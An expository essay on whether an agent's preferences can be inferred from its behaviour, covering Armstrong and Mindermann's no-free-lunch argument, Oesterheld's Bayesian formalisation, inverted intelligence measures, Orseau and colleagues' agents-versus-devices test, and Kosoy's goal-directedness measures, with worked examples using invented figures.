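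People seem to use simplicity when they judge motives. Suppose a man says he wants to help the poor, but gives little, gives only when others are watching, and gives to charities that achieve nothing. Most observers would conclude that he wants to look generous, because that explains all three facts, while if he were sincere each would need a separate excuse. Simplicity helps here, but the observers are choosing between two ordinary human motives. They never considered that the man might want nothing, or might want to do exactly what he does, and a simplicity prior over all pairs has to include both possibilities.

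### Why more evidence does not change the odds

Two pairs that produce the same policy predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can change their relative odds. This means that evidence can't correct a bad prior between them, whereas in most of science it eventually outweighs a bad prior and limits the harm.

Armstrong illustrates this in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a rival to general relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could distinguish the two theories. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but applying it makes little practical difference, because an engineer who believes in the angels will calculate the same orbits as one who doesn't. With preferences, the choice matters a great deal, because two pairs can predict exactly the same behaviour from a person and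 still imply opposite instructions for a helper.

A reader's comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of a man who drinks a lot of coffee. One theory is that he would like to drink less but can't wake up without it. If so, a helper should help him cut down. Another theory is that he has wanted heroin all along, since he would be happy and act like someone who wants it if he tried it, and that his mistake is never having tried it. With a suitable account of his errors, each theory fits everything he does. Someone who finds the heroin theory absurd is relying on a view about which of his choices are errors.

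Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, builds a fuller example. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which gives bidders a reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The announcer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour", and mentions a random high or low number before each sale. To put invented prices on it, suppose the person bids 6 for milk and 4 for dark, plus 1 after a high number and minus 1 after a low one. Six explanations give exactly these bids:

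| What the person wants | Biases |
|---|---|
| Milk chocolate | Random numbers pull the bid towards them |
| Milk chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a price near the number just heard | None |
| Dark chocolate | Random numbers pull the bid, and the words "sweet" and "sour" shift it by 2 |
| Dark chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a nearby price | The words shift the bid by 2 |
| Dark chocolate, but enjoyed less when someone calls it "sour", and milk enjoyed more as "sweet" | Random numbers pull the bid |
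| The same as the row above, and the pleasure of naming a nearby price | None |

In the four rows with dark chocolate, the person starts from 6 for dark and 4 for milk, and the words reverse the two prices. A friend buying a present would choose milk based on the first two rows, but should probably choose dark based on the third.

In another experiment, the announcer could let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming nearby prices might ask for a low number, so that they can name a price near it without bidding much. Someone who knows that random numbers distort their bids might ask for the price they already had in mind. If the bidder asks for that price, the theory of enjoyment needs another pleasure to explain the choice, and starts to look contrived.

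Armstrong replies that it looks contrived only to those who already know a lot about people. They assume that bidders want money, spend it fairly sensibly, and can sometimes notice their own biases. A program without this knowledge would have to count bits, and human intuition is a poor guide to that count. A program for a thunder god's mind would be far longer than one for Maxwell's equations, yet many people find Thor the simpler idea. Armstrong also claims that full rationality will always be the simpler model, but this again depends on the conjecture. The weaker claim, that the greedy pair is within c bits of the simplest explanation, is secure even after new experiments, because their results become part of the policy, as with the joined mazes, and the greedy pair can be built from the enlarged policy.

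### Charging for computing time

The greedy pair is short but inefficient. To choose among ten actions, the greedy design looks up the reward of each one, and each time R_π runs the program for π to check whether π would choose that action. The pair therefore does about ten times as much work as the policy alone. A measure of complexity that takes running time into account might penalise it.

The appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper considers two such measures. Write l for the length of a program and t for the time the pair takes to run:

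$$Kt = \min\,[\,l(p)+l(R)+\log t\,] \qquad KT = \min\,[\,l(p)+l(R)+t\,]$$

Kt, which derives from work by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds one bit each time the running time doubles. Multiplying the running time by ten adds about 3.3 bits, which would barely reduce the gap of 450 in the invented table. KT instead adds the full number of steps. If the program for π needs 1,000 steps to choose an action, the greedy pair needs about 10,000, and the extra 9,000 would make it far more complex than the endorsed pair, provided that the endorsed pair itself runs quickly.

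Neither penalty applies to the indifferent pair, because its design never looks at the reward and so runs as fast as the policy. To avoid the penalties for the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann let designs read a reward function's source code as well as query its values. Their altered greedy design first checks whether the code has the form "run this program and return 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs the program once and takes the action the program outputs. If not, it compares rewards as before. The altered design always makes the same choices as the original, but without the repeated work. In Proposition 10, they state that Proposition 7 carries over to both measures with this change, but they only sketch the proof.

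The indifferent pair is enough to make the point, and it avoids the fair objection that a design which reads the reward's source code to find out what to do no longer treats the reward as a goal. Proposition 10 has the same limit as Proposition 7, since it shows that degenerate pairs are simple but leaves open how complex the endorsed pair is. A measure of length alone also admits bizarre competitors, such as a short program that simulates a simple universe for aeons until something in it happens to write out the commuter's policy. Some readers think that penalising running time might favour the endorsed pair, because brains are finite and have to work quickly. Nobody has shown that this penalty puts the endorsed pair first, and Proposition 8 gives a reason to doubt that it would separate the pair from its reverse, since a pair of minus signs takes almost no time to run.

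Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple design. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two halves should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture of them. The commuter could follow the indifferent pair from Monday to Wednesday and the greedy pair for the rest of the week. That divides the complexity between design and reward, and any other proportion is just as easy to arrange.

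These results concern description length and closely related measures. Machine learning systems more often use regularisation, which penalises models with large or numerous parameters. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's post about the theorem, the proof doesn't clearly extend to such penalties, though the editor suggests they would fail too. Vanessa Kosoy proposes using complexity differently, by comparing how hard a behaviour is to produce with how long its goal takes to state.

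A reader of the same post proposed that the design should be quick to compute and good at getting its reward, and that the reward function should be simple. Together these conditions would rule out all three degenerate pairs, because the indifferent and reversed designs don't pursue their rewards, and R_π is about as complicated as the policy. But the reader noticed that the conditions tend to pick out simple by-products of human activity, such as increasing entropy, which nearly everything people do does very effectively. Another commenter worried about requiring people to be good at getting what they want. If human actions, through effects that nobody yet understands, are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, an observer who applied that requirement might conclude that people prefer that future.

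## Matching an arbitrary program to a chosen design

Counting bits may not identify the right pair of design and preference, but an observer can avoid comparing pairs by choosing one design in advance. The chosen design D returns a policy D(U) for each utility function U. The observer takes a program that somebody else wrote and looks for a U that makes D(U) behave as the program does after every possible history. If there is one, the observer treats it as the program's preference, even if the program's code contains nothing that resembles U or D.

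Suppose the program steers a robot along a hospital corridor with doors to a pharmacy, a ward and an office. The design D takes the shortest route to the door with the highest score under the utility function U. If the program makes a detour, no U matches it. If it goes straight to the pharmacy, the number of matching functions depends on which ones the observer allows. Exactly one matches if U must give 1 to one door and 0 to the others, but many match if U can give each door any score. Some of these rank the ward second and others the office, which would matter if the hospital later closed the pharmacy.

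By 2013 a participant on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, was proposing a single mathematical operation that would infer any agent's utility function from a brain scan or chat logs. It would work for humans, animals, aliens and other programs. A sceptic asked how anyone could derive a utility function from a complete simulation of a brain, since predicting what the brain does is a different task. Another participant had hoped it would be enough to search for a simple utility function that explained the facts. He came to doubt this, partly because it is hard to distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means in its present circumstances.

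### A match that always exists

If D is an optimiser and U can score whole histories, every program that always returns a definite action has a match. The observer only has to take the greedy pair's reward function, which rewards the agent for doing what the program does, and add it up over the whole history. With π(h) for the program's action after history h, this gives

$$U=\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\,[\,a_t=\pi(h_t)\,]$$

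The bracket is the reward at step t, either 1 or 0. With β at 0.9, an agent that always acts as the program does collects 10 points in total. A single departure at step t loses 0.9ᵗ points, which the agent cannot recover later. The best policy is therefore π, after every history and in every environment, whatever D believes about the environment.

This argument doesn't apply to a program that randomises, like the drinks agent, but the noisily rational design can match it exactly. If λ is 1 and the scores for tea, coffee and water are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 (the natural logarithms of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), the design chooses each drink as often as the agent does.

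An observer can narrow the design class from every conceivable design to a single one and still be unable to reject any program. The utility function the search returns is the program written in another form. A critic on LessWrong mocked such preferences by imagining a man who loves to step off on his left foot whenever he sees a deodorant advertisement on certain politicians' birthdays. The proposer replied that his utility functions scored possible universes, not choices. That helps only if the functions can't refer to the program's actions, but those actions are events in the universe, so a function of the universe's whole history can reward them.

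The observer therefore has to restrict the utility functions too. One restriction is to let U depend only on how things end up. This excludes the function above, but it also excludes real preferences, such as wanting to win without cheating. Other observers consider only a short list of goals, or give longer utility functions less probability. Restricting D more tightly would also make matches rarer, but the observer would need a reason to think the program has such a narrow design.

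### Why no program can find every exact match

Once the utility functions are restricted, a program may not match any of them. No general procedure can determine whether it does, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing's 1936 work led to the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Suppose that, for one particular U, a checker could tell whether any given program behaves as D(U) does after every history. Take any program q and build a robot controller that runs q for n steps on day n. If q has not stopped by then, the controller does what D(U) would do; otherwise it does something else. The controller matches D(U) forever exactly when q never stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. This controller produces an action every day, so the difficulty doesn't come from programs that hang.

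Limiting the goals to a short list doesn't help. With four utility functions, the controller can follow D under one of them until q stops, then contradict a different one on each of the next four days. It therefore matches D under at least one of the four exactly when q never stops.

An observer who compares a program with D(U) one history at a time will eventually find any mismatch, but can never confirm a match. If both have limited memory, the observer can in principle check every combination of their internal states, but a program with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ states.

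Most observers also don't need an exact match. A robot that takes a wrong turn once in a thousand trips to the pharmacy still seems to want to reach the pharmacy. Approximate matching gives each U a score, so the observer can pick the highest-scoring U or weigh them all. The score can measure how probable the program would be if U were its goal, or how much of U the program achieves.

### How probable the program is, given the goal

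*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) scores goals by probability. Oesterheld wants to formalize the moral view that we should satisfy preferences, in a world where nobody has said in advance which things are agents. His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells, each in one of a few states, with a fixed rule that updates them all at every step. An agent is only a pattern of cells, and a utility function scores the world's entire history.

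Oesterheld starts from how we might study a strange organism. We could put it in different surroundings and see what it tends to increase. But entropy increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so we wouldn't conclude that the organism wants more entropy. Bayes' theorem captures this reasoning. For a pattern x that exists at a certain time,

$$P(U\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid U)\,P(U)}{P(x)}$$

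P(x | U) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise U would have picked x to exist at that time. Oesterheld thus treats "x wants U" as equivalent to "someone who wanted U chose x". He suggests a simplicity prior for P(U).

Suppose 1,024 patterns could occupy the same space, and all of them increase entropy equally well. A chooser who wanted to increase entropy would pick a given pattern x with probability 1/1,024. If x is one of the eight patterns that best gather live cells into a corner, a chooser with that goal would pick x with probability 1/8. With equal priors, observing the choice of x makes the corner goal 128 times as probable as the entropy goal.

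But a chooser who wanted exactly x to exist would pick it with probability 1, so the choice of x favours that goal over the corner goal by eight to one. This is the tailor-made utility function again, and only the prior can count against it. If "exactly x" takes five more bits to state than the corner goal, the prior favours the corner goal by 32 to one, which leaves the corner goal ahead by four to one overall. If it takes only two more bits, the tailor-made goal is ahead by two to one.

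Oesterheld defines the pattern's welfare as the average of all utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, rather than choosing a single function. He expects that for meaningless patterns, most of the weight will fall on functions that are indifferent to everything. On his account, there is no hidden true goal that could make these probabilities wrong, because physically there is only the pattern.

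The formula is a definition that nobody can compute, because the simplicity prior is incomputable. Oesterheld therefore could not apply it even to a small simulation. He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. P(x | U) also requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should consider what its actions cause or what they are evidence for. In a later paper, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld adds that assuming rationality from the outside seems to fail for beliefs, because a brain can physically contain information that its owner can't use. He suggests studying the algorithm an organism runs instead of all its physical details, perhaps for preferences as well.

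*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) also proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. The framework draws on Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, the source of the simplicity prior, and on the speed prior, which also penalises explanations that take long to compute.

### Turning an intelligence test round

The other kind of score asks how well the program does by each U. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. In their version the environment supplies the reward, so there is no preference to infer. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, asked whether utility functions could replace the rewards, and *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, another post, notes that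 the method easily accommodates them. The measure then depends on both the agent A and the utility function U:

$$I(A,U)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_U^{A,\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is its description length, and V is the value that A achieves in μ according to U. The usual procedure fixes U and compares agents. The best possible agent is AIXI, which no computer can run. The reversed procedure fixes the agent and looks for the U under which that agent scores highest.

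Taken literally, this fails at once, because a utility function that gives everything the top score rates every program as perfect. An early forum proposal corrected for this by choosing the U for which the program is most likely to outscore a random program. Invented numbers for the hospital robot show what the correction does:

| Candidate U | Robot's score | Random programs it beats |
|---|---|---|
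| Everything is worth 1 | 1.00 | None |
| Reaching the pharmacy soon | 0.90 | 99.9% |
| Doing exactly what this program does | 1.00 | Almost all |

The correction rules out the utility function that rewards everything, but the tailor-made one now ranks highest. The proposer acknowledged that simple utility functions might need extra weight.

A follow-up to *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, posted in April 2013, gave them that weight. It treats the agent as the product of an optimisation process of limited power, such as evolution or a programmer, and asks what that process was aiming at. One way to write this uses the noisily rational rule for the process:

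$$P(U\mid A)\ \propto\ 2^{-K(U)}\;\frac{e^{\lambda I(A,U)}}{\sum_{A'}e^{\lambda I(A',U)}}$$

A′ runs over all the agents the process could have produced. This is Oesterheld's formula with a particular kind of chooser, so the two ways of scoring coincide here. The denominator penalises utility functions that are easy to satisfy. The power λ must be finite, because an infinite λ would allow only perfect agents, and humans aren't perfect at getting what they want. The post suggested putting a simplicity prior on λ as well.

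The reversed measure also inherits faults from the original. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* points out that Legg and Hutter's agent is outside the world it acts on, so nothing can damage it, and that the scores depend on actions and observations instead of the world itself. An observer using such scores couldn't distinguish a parent who wants her children fed from one who only wants to see them looking fed. The results also depend on which environments are included. A reader of the post noted that humans evolved for conditions on Earth, not for arbitrary worlds. Most people are good at keeping warm on Earth but might be very bad at it across all computable environments, and the reversed measure could then miss that they want to be warm.

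Defenders of the approach think that imperfect agents still have definite goals. One of them described a chess program that sometimes moves quickly by simple rules, such as giving check whenever possible, and sometimes searches ten moves ahead. Many of its moves are poor, but it seems right to say that it is trying to win. A critic replied that some people's preferences run in a cycle, and that nothing known about the brain suggests a consistent ranking underneath. We can check a method for inferring preferences against the chess program because we know what its makers wanted, but we have no such check for a person, so the method could give wrong answers without anyone noticing.

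### What does a committee want?

A sceptic asked what the best-score method would return for a committee. The right answer seems to be a fair bargain between the members, but the sceptic doubted that the method would find one by looking for the preferences the committee satisfies most effectively.

A defender replied by considering every utility function under which the committee's policy π is best:

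$$C(\pi)=\{\,U:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]\ \text{for every available policy}\ \pi'\,\}$$

𝔼 is the average value of U over the outcomes a policy leads to. This set is a cone, because adding two members or multiplying one by a positive number gives another member.

Suppose Ann and Ben must agree on what to build on an empty plot. Their utilities, and a plain average of the two, are:

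| Project | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pool | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Library | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stadium (not yet possible) | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

Ann and Ben choose the library. The cone contains every utility function U under which the library scores at least as high as the park and the pool. It includes the weighted averages of Ann's and Ben's utilities in which Ann's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. More generally, if a committee's policy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would help one member without hurting another, the cone contains some weighted average of the members' utilities.

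The defender argued that the cone narrows as the choices get more complex, so a function near its centre would approximate such an average. But this requires the same outcomes to appear in many choices. A single choice of the library doesn't show how the committee ranks the park against the pool, and the cone includes functions that rate the pool as a catastrophe. If each sequence of decisions counts as a separate outcome, U can again score whole histories, and the cone always includes the function that rewards the committee for whatever it does.

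Even a good approximation may not preserve the bargain when new options appear. Suppose the observer settles on equal weights, and a more powerful helper can also build a stadium. The average favours the stadium, which leaves Ben with almost nothing. Nash bargaining, a standard theory of fair division, picks the option with the largest product of the members' gains. If an empty plot is worth 0 to both members and they can't choose by lottery, that option is still the library, with a product of 49 against 20 for the stadium. The defender accepted that bargains don't carry over to a larger set of options, but was unsure how serious a flaw this was.

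The sceptic mainly objected that real committees are not efficient. Suppose Ann and Ben quarrel until the deadline passes and the plot stays empty. The cone then contains only functions that rate an empty plot at least as high as anything else, and no weighted average of their utilities does that. The method would produce a preference that neither of them has. The defender proposed modelling the committee's limited reasoning along with its goal, but conceded that fitting both at once might explain the data too easily. The sceptic preferred to predict what the members would decide after long reflection.

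### Goals against mechanical descriptions

Sometimes the best conclusion is that a program has no goal worth mentioning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between predicting what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance, and predicting it by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this distinction into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*.

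They illustrate it with a stone, a thermostat and a program that plays go. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The go program's neural network is a huge list of numbers that look arbitrary, but saying that the program wants to win takes only a few words. This holds even when the network only reacts to the board, without searching ahead.

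In the calculation, a *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a goal together with a planner that pursues it. M_d is the average probability that the devices give to the observed actions, and M_g is the average for the agents. Starting from even odds,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

The agents can make mistakes. At each step they take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. If there are four possible actions and always exactly one best one, then T steps with k mistakes have probability

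$$P(\text{actions}\mid U)=\frac{1}{3^{k}}\cdot\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

Twenty perfect steps have a probability of 1/21. One mistake reduces this to 1/1,260, still far higher than the one in a trillion for the same steps under random movement.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle moving around a small grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The devices reacted only to the cell in front of the triangle and to its last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion different rules. The researchers chose the triangle's path themselves and calculated how well each kind of explanation fitted. Their scores are negative logarithms of probability, so lower is better, and a gap of 6.9 means odds of about a thousand to one:

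| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if agents can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
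| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so an agent following a simple reactive rule was unlikely to get there.

The verdicts depend heavily on which agents the observer includes. The triangle that went to two balloons looks like a device if agents must keep one goal, and very much like an agent if they can switch. "Keep clear of walls" was not among the four goals, so the triangle that turned at walls had little chance of counting as an agent. The random path comes out as a device with 92 per cent probability, though no simple device explains it well either. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition relative to the observer. They did not compare the verdicts with people's judgements, and they used a grid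 with four goals, although the theory is meant to cover arbitrary programs.

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2022) gives a formal causal definition of agency, based on how a system would respond to changes. *Discovering Agents*, a post about the same work, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent that wants to stop the water. This test rules out systems that serve a goal by accident, but the observer still has to decide which goals to consider.

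Orseau and colleagues also describe a version, which they call "inverting" AIXI, that replaces the hand-picked list with every computable device and every computable reward function. Each gets less weight the longer its description. But they point out that a device can consist of a planner with a goal written into it, so describing an agent as a device takes at most as many extra bits as the planner does. No amount of evidence can push the odds in favour of agency beyond the limit this sets.

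The odds in favour of a device have a much lower limit, because the tailor-made utility function can turn any device that doesn't randomise into an agent with only a few extra bits. In the small experiment, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that the triangle that ran in circles was a device. If every computable goal were allowed, the triangle would look almost as much like an agent that wants to run in circles.

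The speed prior gives less weight to devices that contain a planner, because planning takes time. Orseau and colleagues warn that this may make everything look like an agent, since their agents are not penalised for planning. They suggest compensating by penalising the length of a goal twice, with a prior of $2^{-2\ell(U)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(U)}$, where ℓ(U) is the length of U in bits. If running time is ignored, a goal is then preferred to a device that fits equally well only if the goal is less than half as long. The tailor-made goal does not meet this condition because it is at least about as long as the device it copies. The factor of two is only an example and is not determined by the program's behaviour, but its effect is close to requiring that behaviour be harder to produce than its goal is to state.

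## Requiring that the behaviour be harder to produce than the goal is to state

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, gave a definition of goal-directed intelligence in which a policy is directed at a goal only if every policy that serves the goal equally well is much harder to produce than the goal is to state.

Kosoy's agents have a utility function U and a prior ζ, their initial beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. If the observer only requires a policy to be the best one for some U and some ζ, every policy qualifies, because U can be chosen to fit the policy. Contrived beliefs work just as well, since an agent that expects a catastrophe whenever it departs from its routine has a reason to keep to the routine, whatever it wants.

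### Why the gap first seemed impossible

The observer could try to exclude contrived explanations by limiting the length of U and ζ. But a limit of 500 bits would be strict in one programming language and lax in another. A very large gap between the length of the policy and the length of its explanation would survive a change of language. Kosoy considered requiring such a gap, but it appeared that no policy could have one. "The best policy for U and ζ" already describes the policy, so

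$$K(\pi)\ \le\ K(U)+K(\zeta)+O(1)$$

The last term is the length of a general program that finds the best policy for any goal and beliefs. The policy can be longer than its explanation by at most this fixed amount.

Kosoy's first solution was to count the amount of computation as well as program length. Suppose the hospital robot gets a new list of 30 wards every morning and always finds the shortest round. Measuring a round only requires adding up distances, but there are about 2¹⁰⁸ possible orders. A short program could try them all, but it would never finish in time for the deliveries.

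To measure the cost, Kosoy represents a policy as a machine that takes in one observation at a time, updates its internal state and acts. A circuit carries out each update, and a program builds the circuit. The machine uses five resources:

| Resource | What it measures | How it enters the total |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Length of the program that builds the circuit | In bits |
| Computation time | Size of the circuit | As a logarithm |
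| Computation space | Depth of the circuit, or the logarithm of the number of internal states if that is larger | Directly |
| Precomputation time | How long the program takes to build the circuit | As a logarithm |
| Precomputation space | Memory the program needs while building it | Directly |

If we think of the circuit as a neural network, precomputation corresponds to training it and computation to running it. The total, C, is a weighted sum of the five. Description has a weight of 1, and the observer chooses the other weights. Kosoy takes logarithms of the times so that searching for an answer adds about as much to C as writing it into the program. If time has a weight of 1, trying 2¹⁰⁸ orders adds 108 to C, the same as writing a 108-bit answer into the program.

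### The definition, with figures

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which every policy π′ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(\pi')\ \ge\ C(U)+D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+g$$

The left-hand side covers the policies that score at least as well as π on U under the agent's beliefs ζ. The complexity of each must be at least the sum of the three terms on the right. C(U) is the complexity of the utility function, including its discount factor. ζ₀ is a universal prior, which gives some weight to every possible environment and more weight to simpler ones. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from ζ₀. It is infinite if the agent rules out something that ζ₀ allows, and at most 50 bits if the agent's beliefs give ζ₀ a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰.

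Suppose the goal of short rounds costs 100, the robot's beliefs about the hospital cost 50, and the cheapest policy that finds rounds as short as the robot's costs 400. Then g is 400 − 100 − 50 = 250. These figures are invented, as are those for two other explanations of the same robot:

| What the robot wants | Cost of the goal | Cost of the beliefs | Cheapest policy that does as well | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
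| Short rounds | 100 | 50 | 400 | 250 |
| To do exactly what its program does | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Nothing in particular, since every outcome is worth 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contrived goal in the second row has to contain the program, so it takes as long to state as the policy it is supposed to explain. It fits any beliefs, including the universal prior, which adds no length. If the robot kept its beliefs about the hospital, g would be −50. The third goal is short, but a robot that never moves satisfies it equally well. The robot's g is the highest value that any explanation gives it, so these two explanations don't lower it from 250.

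The robot doesn't need to be perfect, but its mistakes can greatly reduce g. If its rounds were a quarter longer than necessary, a simple rule such as "go to the nearest ward you haven't visited", with a complexity of 120, might do as well. For the goal of short rounds, g would then be −30. An agent can sincerely pursue a goal and still get no credit for it if it does no better than a simple rule would. This matters for people, who often pursue their goals badly.

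Kosoy argued that nobody can cheat by hiding the policy in the goal or the beliefs, because the policy would then be no harder to produce than the goal and beliefs are to specify. This is right for goals but not always for beliefs, because divergence penalises beliefs for being dogmatic, regardless of how long they take to describe. Suppose a program follows a timetable generated by coin tosses. It could put half its belief on the universal prior and half on a detailed hypothesis in which leaving the timetable ruins everything. The divergence is then at most one bit, however long the timetable is. With a very simple goal that gives enough weight to the distant future, the program can get a high g.

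### The objection from a wrapper

A reader of Kosoy's proposal doubted that it could exclude contrived goals at all. A short piece of code wrapped around a policy turns it into a reward tailored to that policy, with almost no added complexity.

Kosoy replied that the wrapper is disqualified because it adds almost nothing to the policy's length. To earn a high g, the goal has to be much shorter to describe than the policy, and a goal that contains the policy can't be. The reader then pointed out that the wrapper also works in the other direction. One can recover the policy from the contrived reward with a few more bits, so any trick that shortens the reward shortens the policy too, and there could never be a large gap between their lengths. Kosoy agreed that this is true of contrived rewards, but not of all rewards. Getting from "short rounds" to the robot's policy requires solving the routing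 problem, which no short wrapper can do.

### The version without computing limits

Kosoy later realised that she had been wrong about plain description length, and that a gap is possible even without counting computing resources. K(π) is the length of a program that produces the policy. Solomonoff's universal prior combines computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable. When ζ is this prior, "the best policy for U and ζ" describes a policy that no program can produce, so the inequality that ruled out a gap no longer applies.

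In this version K replaces C, and a policy is perfectly goal-directed, with infinite g, if no computable policy does as well. Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant and doesn't change which policies are perfect. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depends much more on the language. Kosoy notes that in some languages the agent with the highest score repeats one action forever, because it expects any other action to lead to an inescapable hell.

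*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme, contains a revised measure called ADAM (Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure):

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big)$$

Here M is a programming language, and the agent's beliefs ζ_M are the simplicity prior for that language. The minimum is the length of the shortest policy that does as well as π, and "sup" means the highest value over all choices of U and M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both. The full complexity of the elaborate fear would now count against the program with the timetable, because a language that makes the fear likely has to contain the timetable. The earlier penalty for beliefs did not ensure this.

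A reader objected that some very capable agents would have low scores, because explicit optimisation is simple to describe. A few extra symbols in a program can specify an astronomically long search through possible plans. If 130 of the robot's 400 units are program length and the rest are computing resources, then counting length alone, the shortest equally good policy takes at most 130 units. That is less than the 150 units for the goal and beliefs, so the robot no longer looks goal-directed. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy accepted the point and said that she expects the version without computing limits to be only a toy model.

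A realistic version therefore needs weights for time and memory, which the behaviour doesn't determine. If the weight on computing were halved, the difficulty of the robot's policy would be at most 130 + 135 = 265, and g for short rounds would fall from 250 to at most 115. The observer has replaced the choice of a programming language, which matters little when g is large, with a choice of weights that can change g substantially.

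### From having a goal to knowing which one

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes how strongly a system is optimising a goal from which goal it is optimising. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the second question. A high g shows that at least one easily stated goal explains the behaviour well, but other such goals may also explain it well.

Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions, and set this against Armstrong's thesis that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone. Take an agent whose policy has intelligence of at least g for the pair (U, ζ), and also for a rival pair (Ũ, ζ̃). Let π* be the best policy for the first pair and π̃* the best for the second. The conjecture is that, for any small ε, there is a g high enough to guarantee

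$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\tilde\pi^{*}}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi^{*}}[U]-\varepsilon$$

An observer who chose the wrong pair and followed its best policy would therefore have almost no regret under the right one.

A critic in the discussion replied that this isn't enough to infer U, because two different utility functions can still have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown U, which doesn't always require identifying U. If the observed policy is already the best possible, the helper can copy it. She hoped to cover the more useful case where an agent does the best it can with limited computing power and a helper with more computing power tries to do better for it. In the same reply, she said she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

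*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* returns to the problem with the agent's beliefs fixed at a known prior ζ. The candidates for the agent's utility function are those that achieve, or nearly achieve, the highest value of

$$\min_{\pi'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]}K(\pi')-K(U)$$

Kosoy doesn't expect this to give a stable answer for every policy, because a rock, for example, has no natural utility function. For perfectly goal-directed policies, she conjectured that any two computable utility functions with the same best policy must be *locally equivalent*, meaning that around any history, one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The multiplier and the constant can differ between parts of the space of histories.

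A reader asked whether an AI's strategy at go would change if one strange position, far from anything it would play, were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. Changing a utility function with values between 0 and 1 to 0 everywhere after an action the agent never takes makes that action less attractive, so the best policy stays the same. But the original and changed functions differ completely in the values they give to what would follow that action.

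The same reader had wondered whether stretching the utility scale unevenly would also leave the policy unchanged. Kosoy said it wouldn't, because uneven stretching changes the value of gambles. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.6 beats an even chance of 1 or 0, but if we square the utilities, the guaranteed option is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5.

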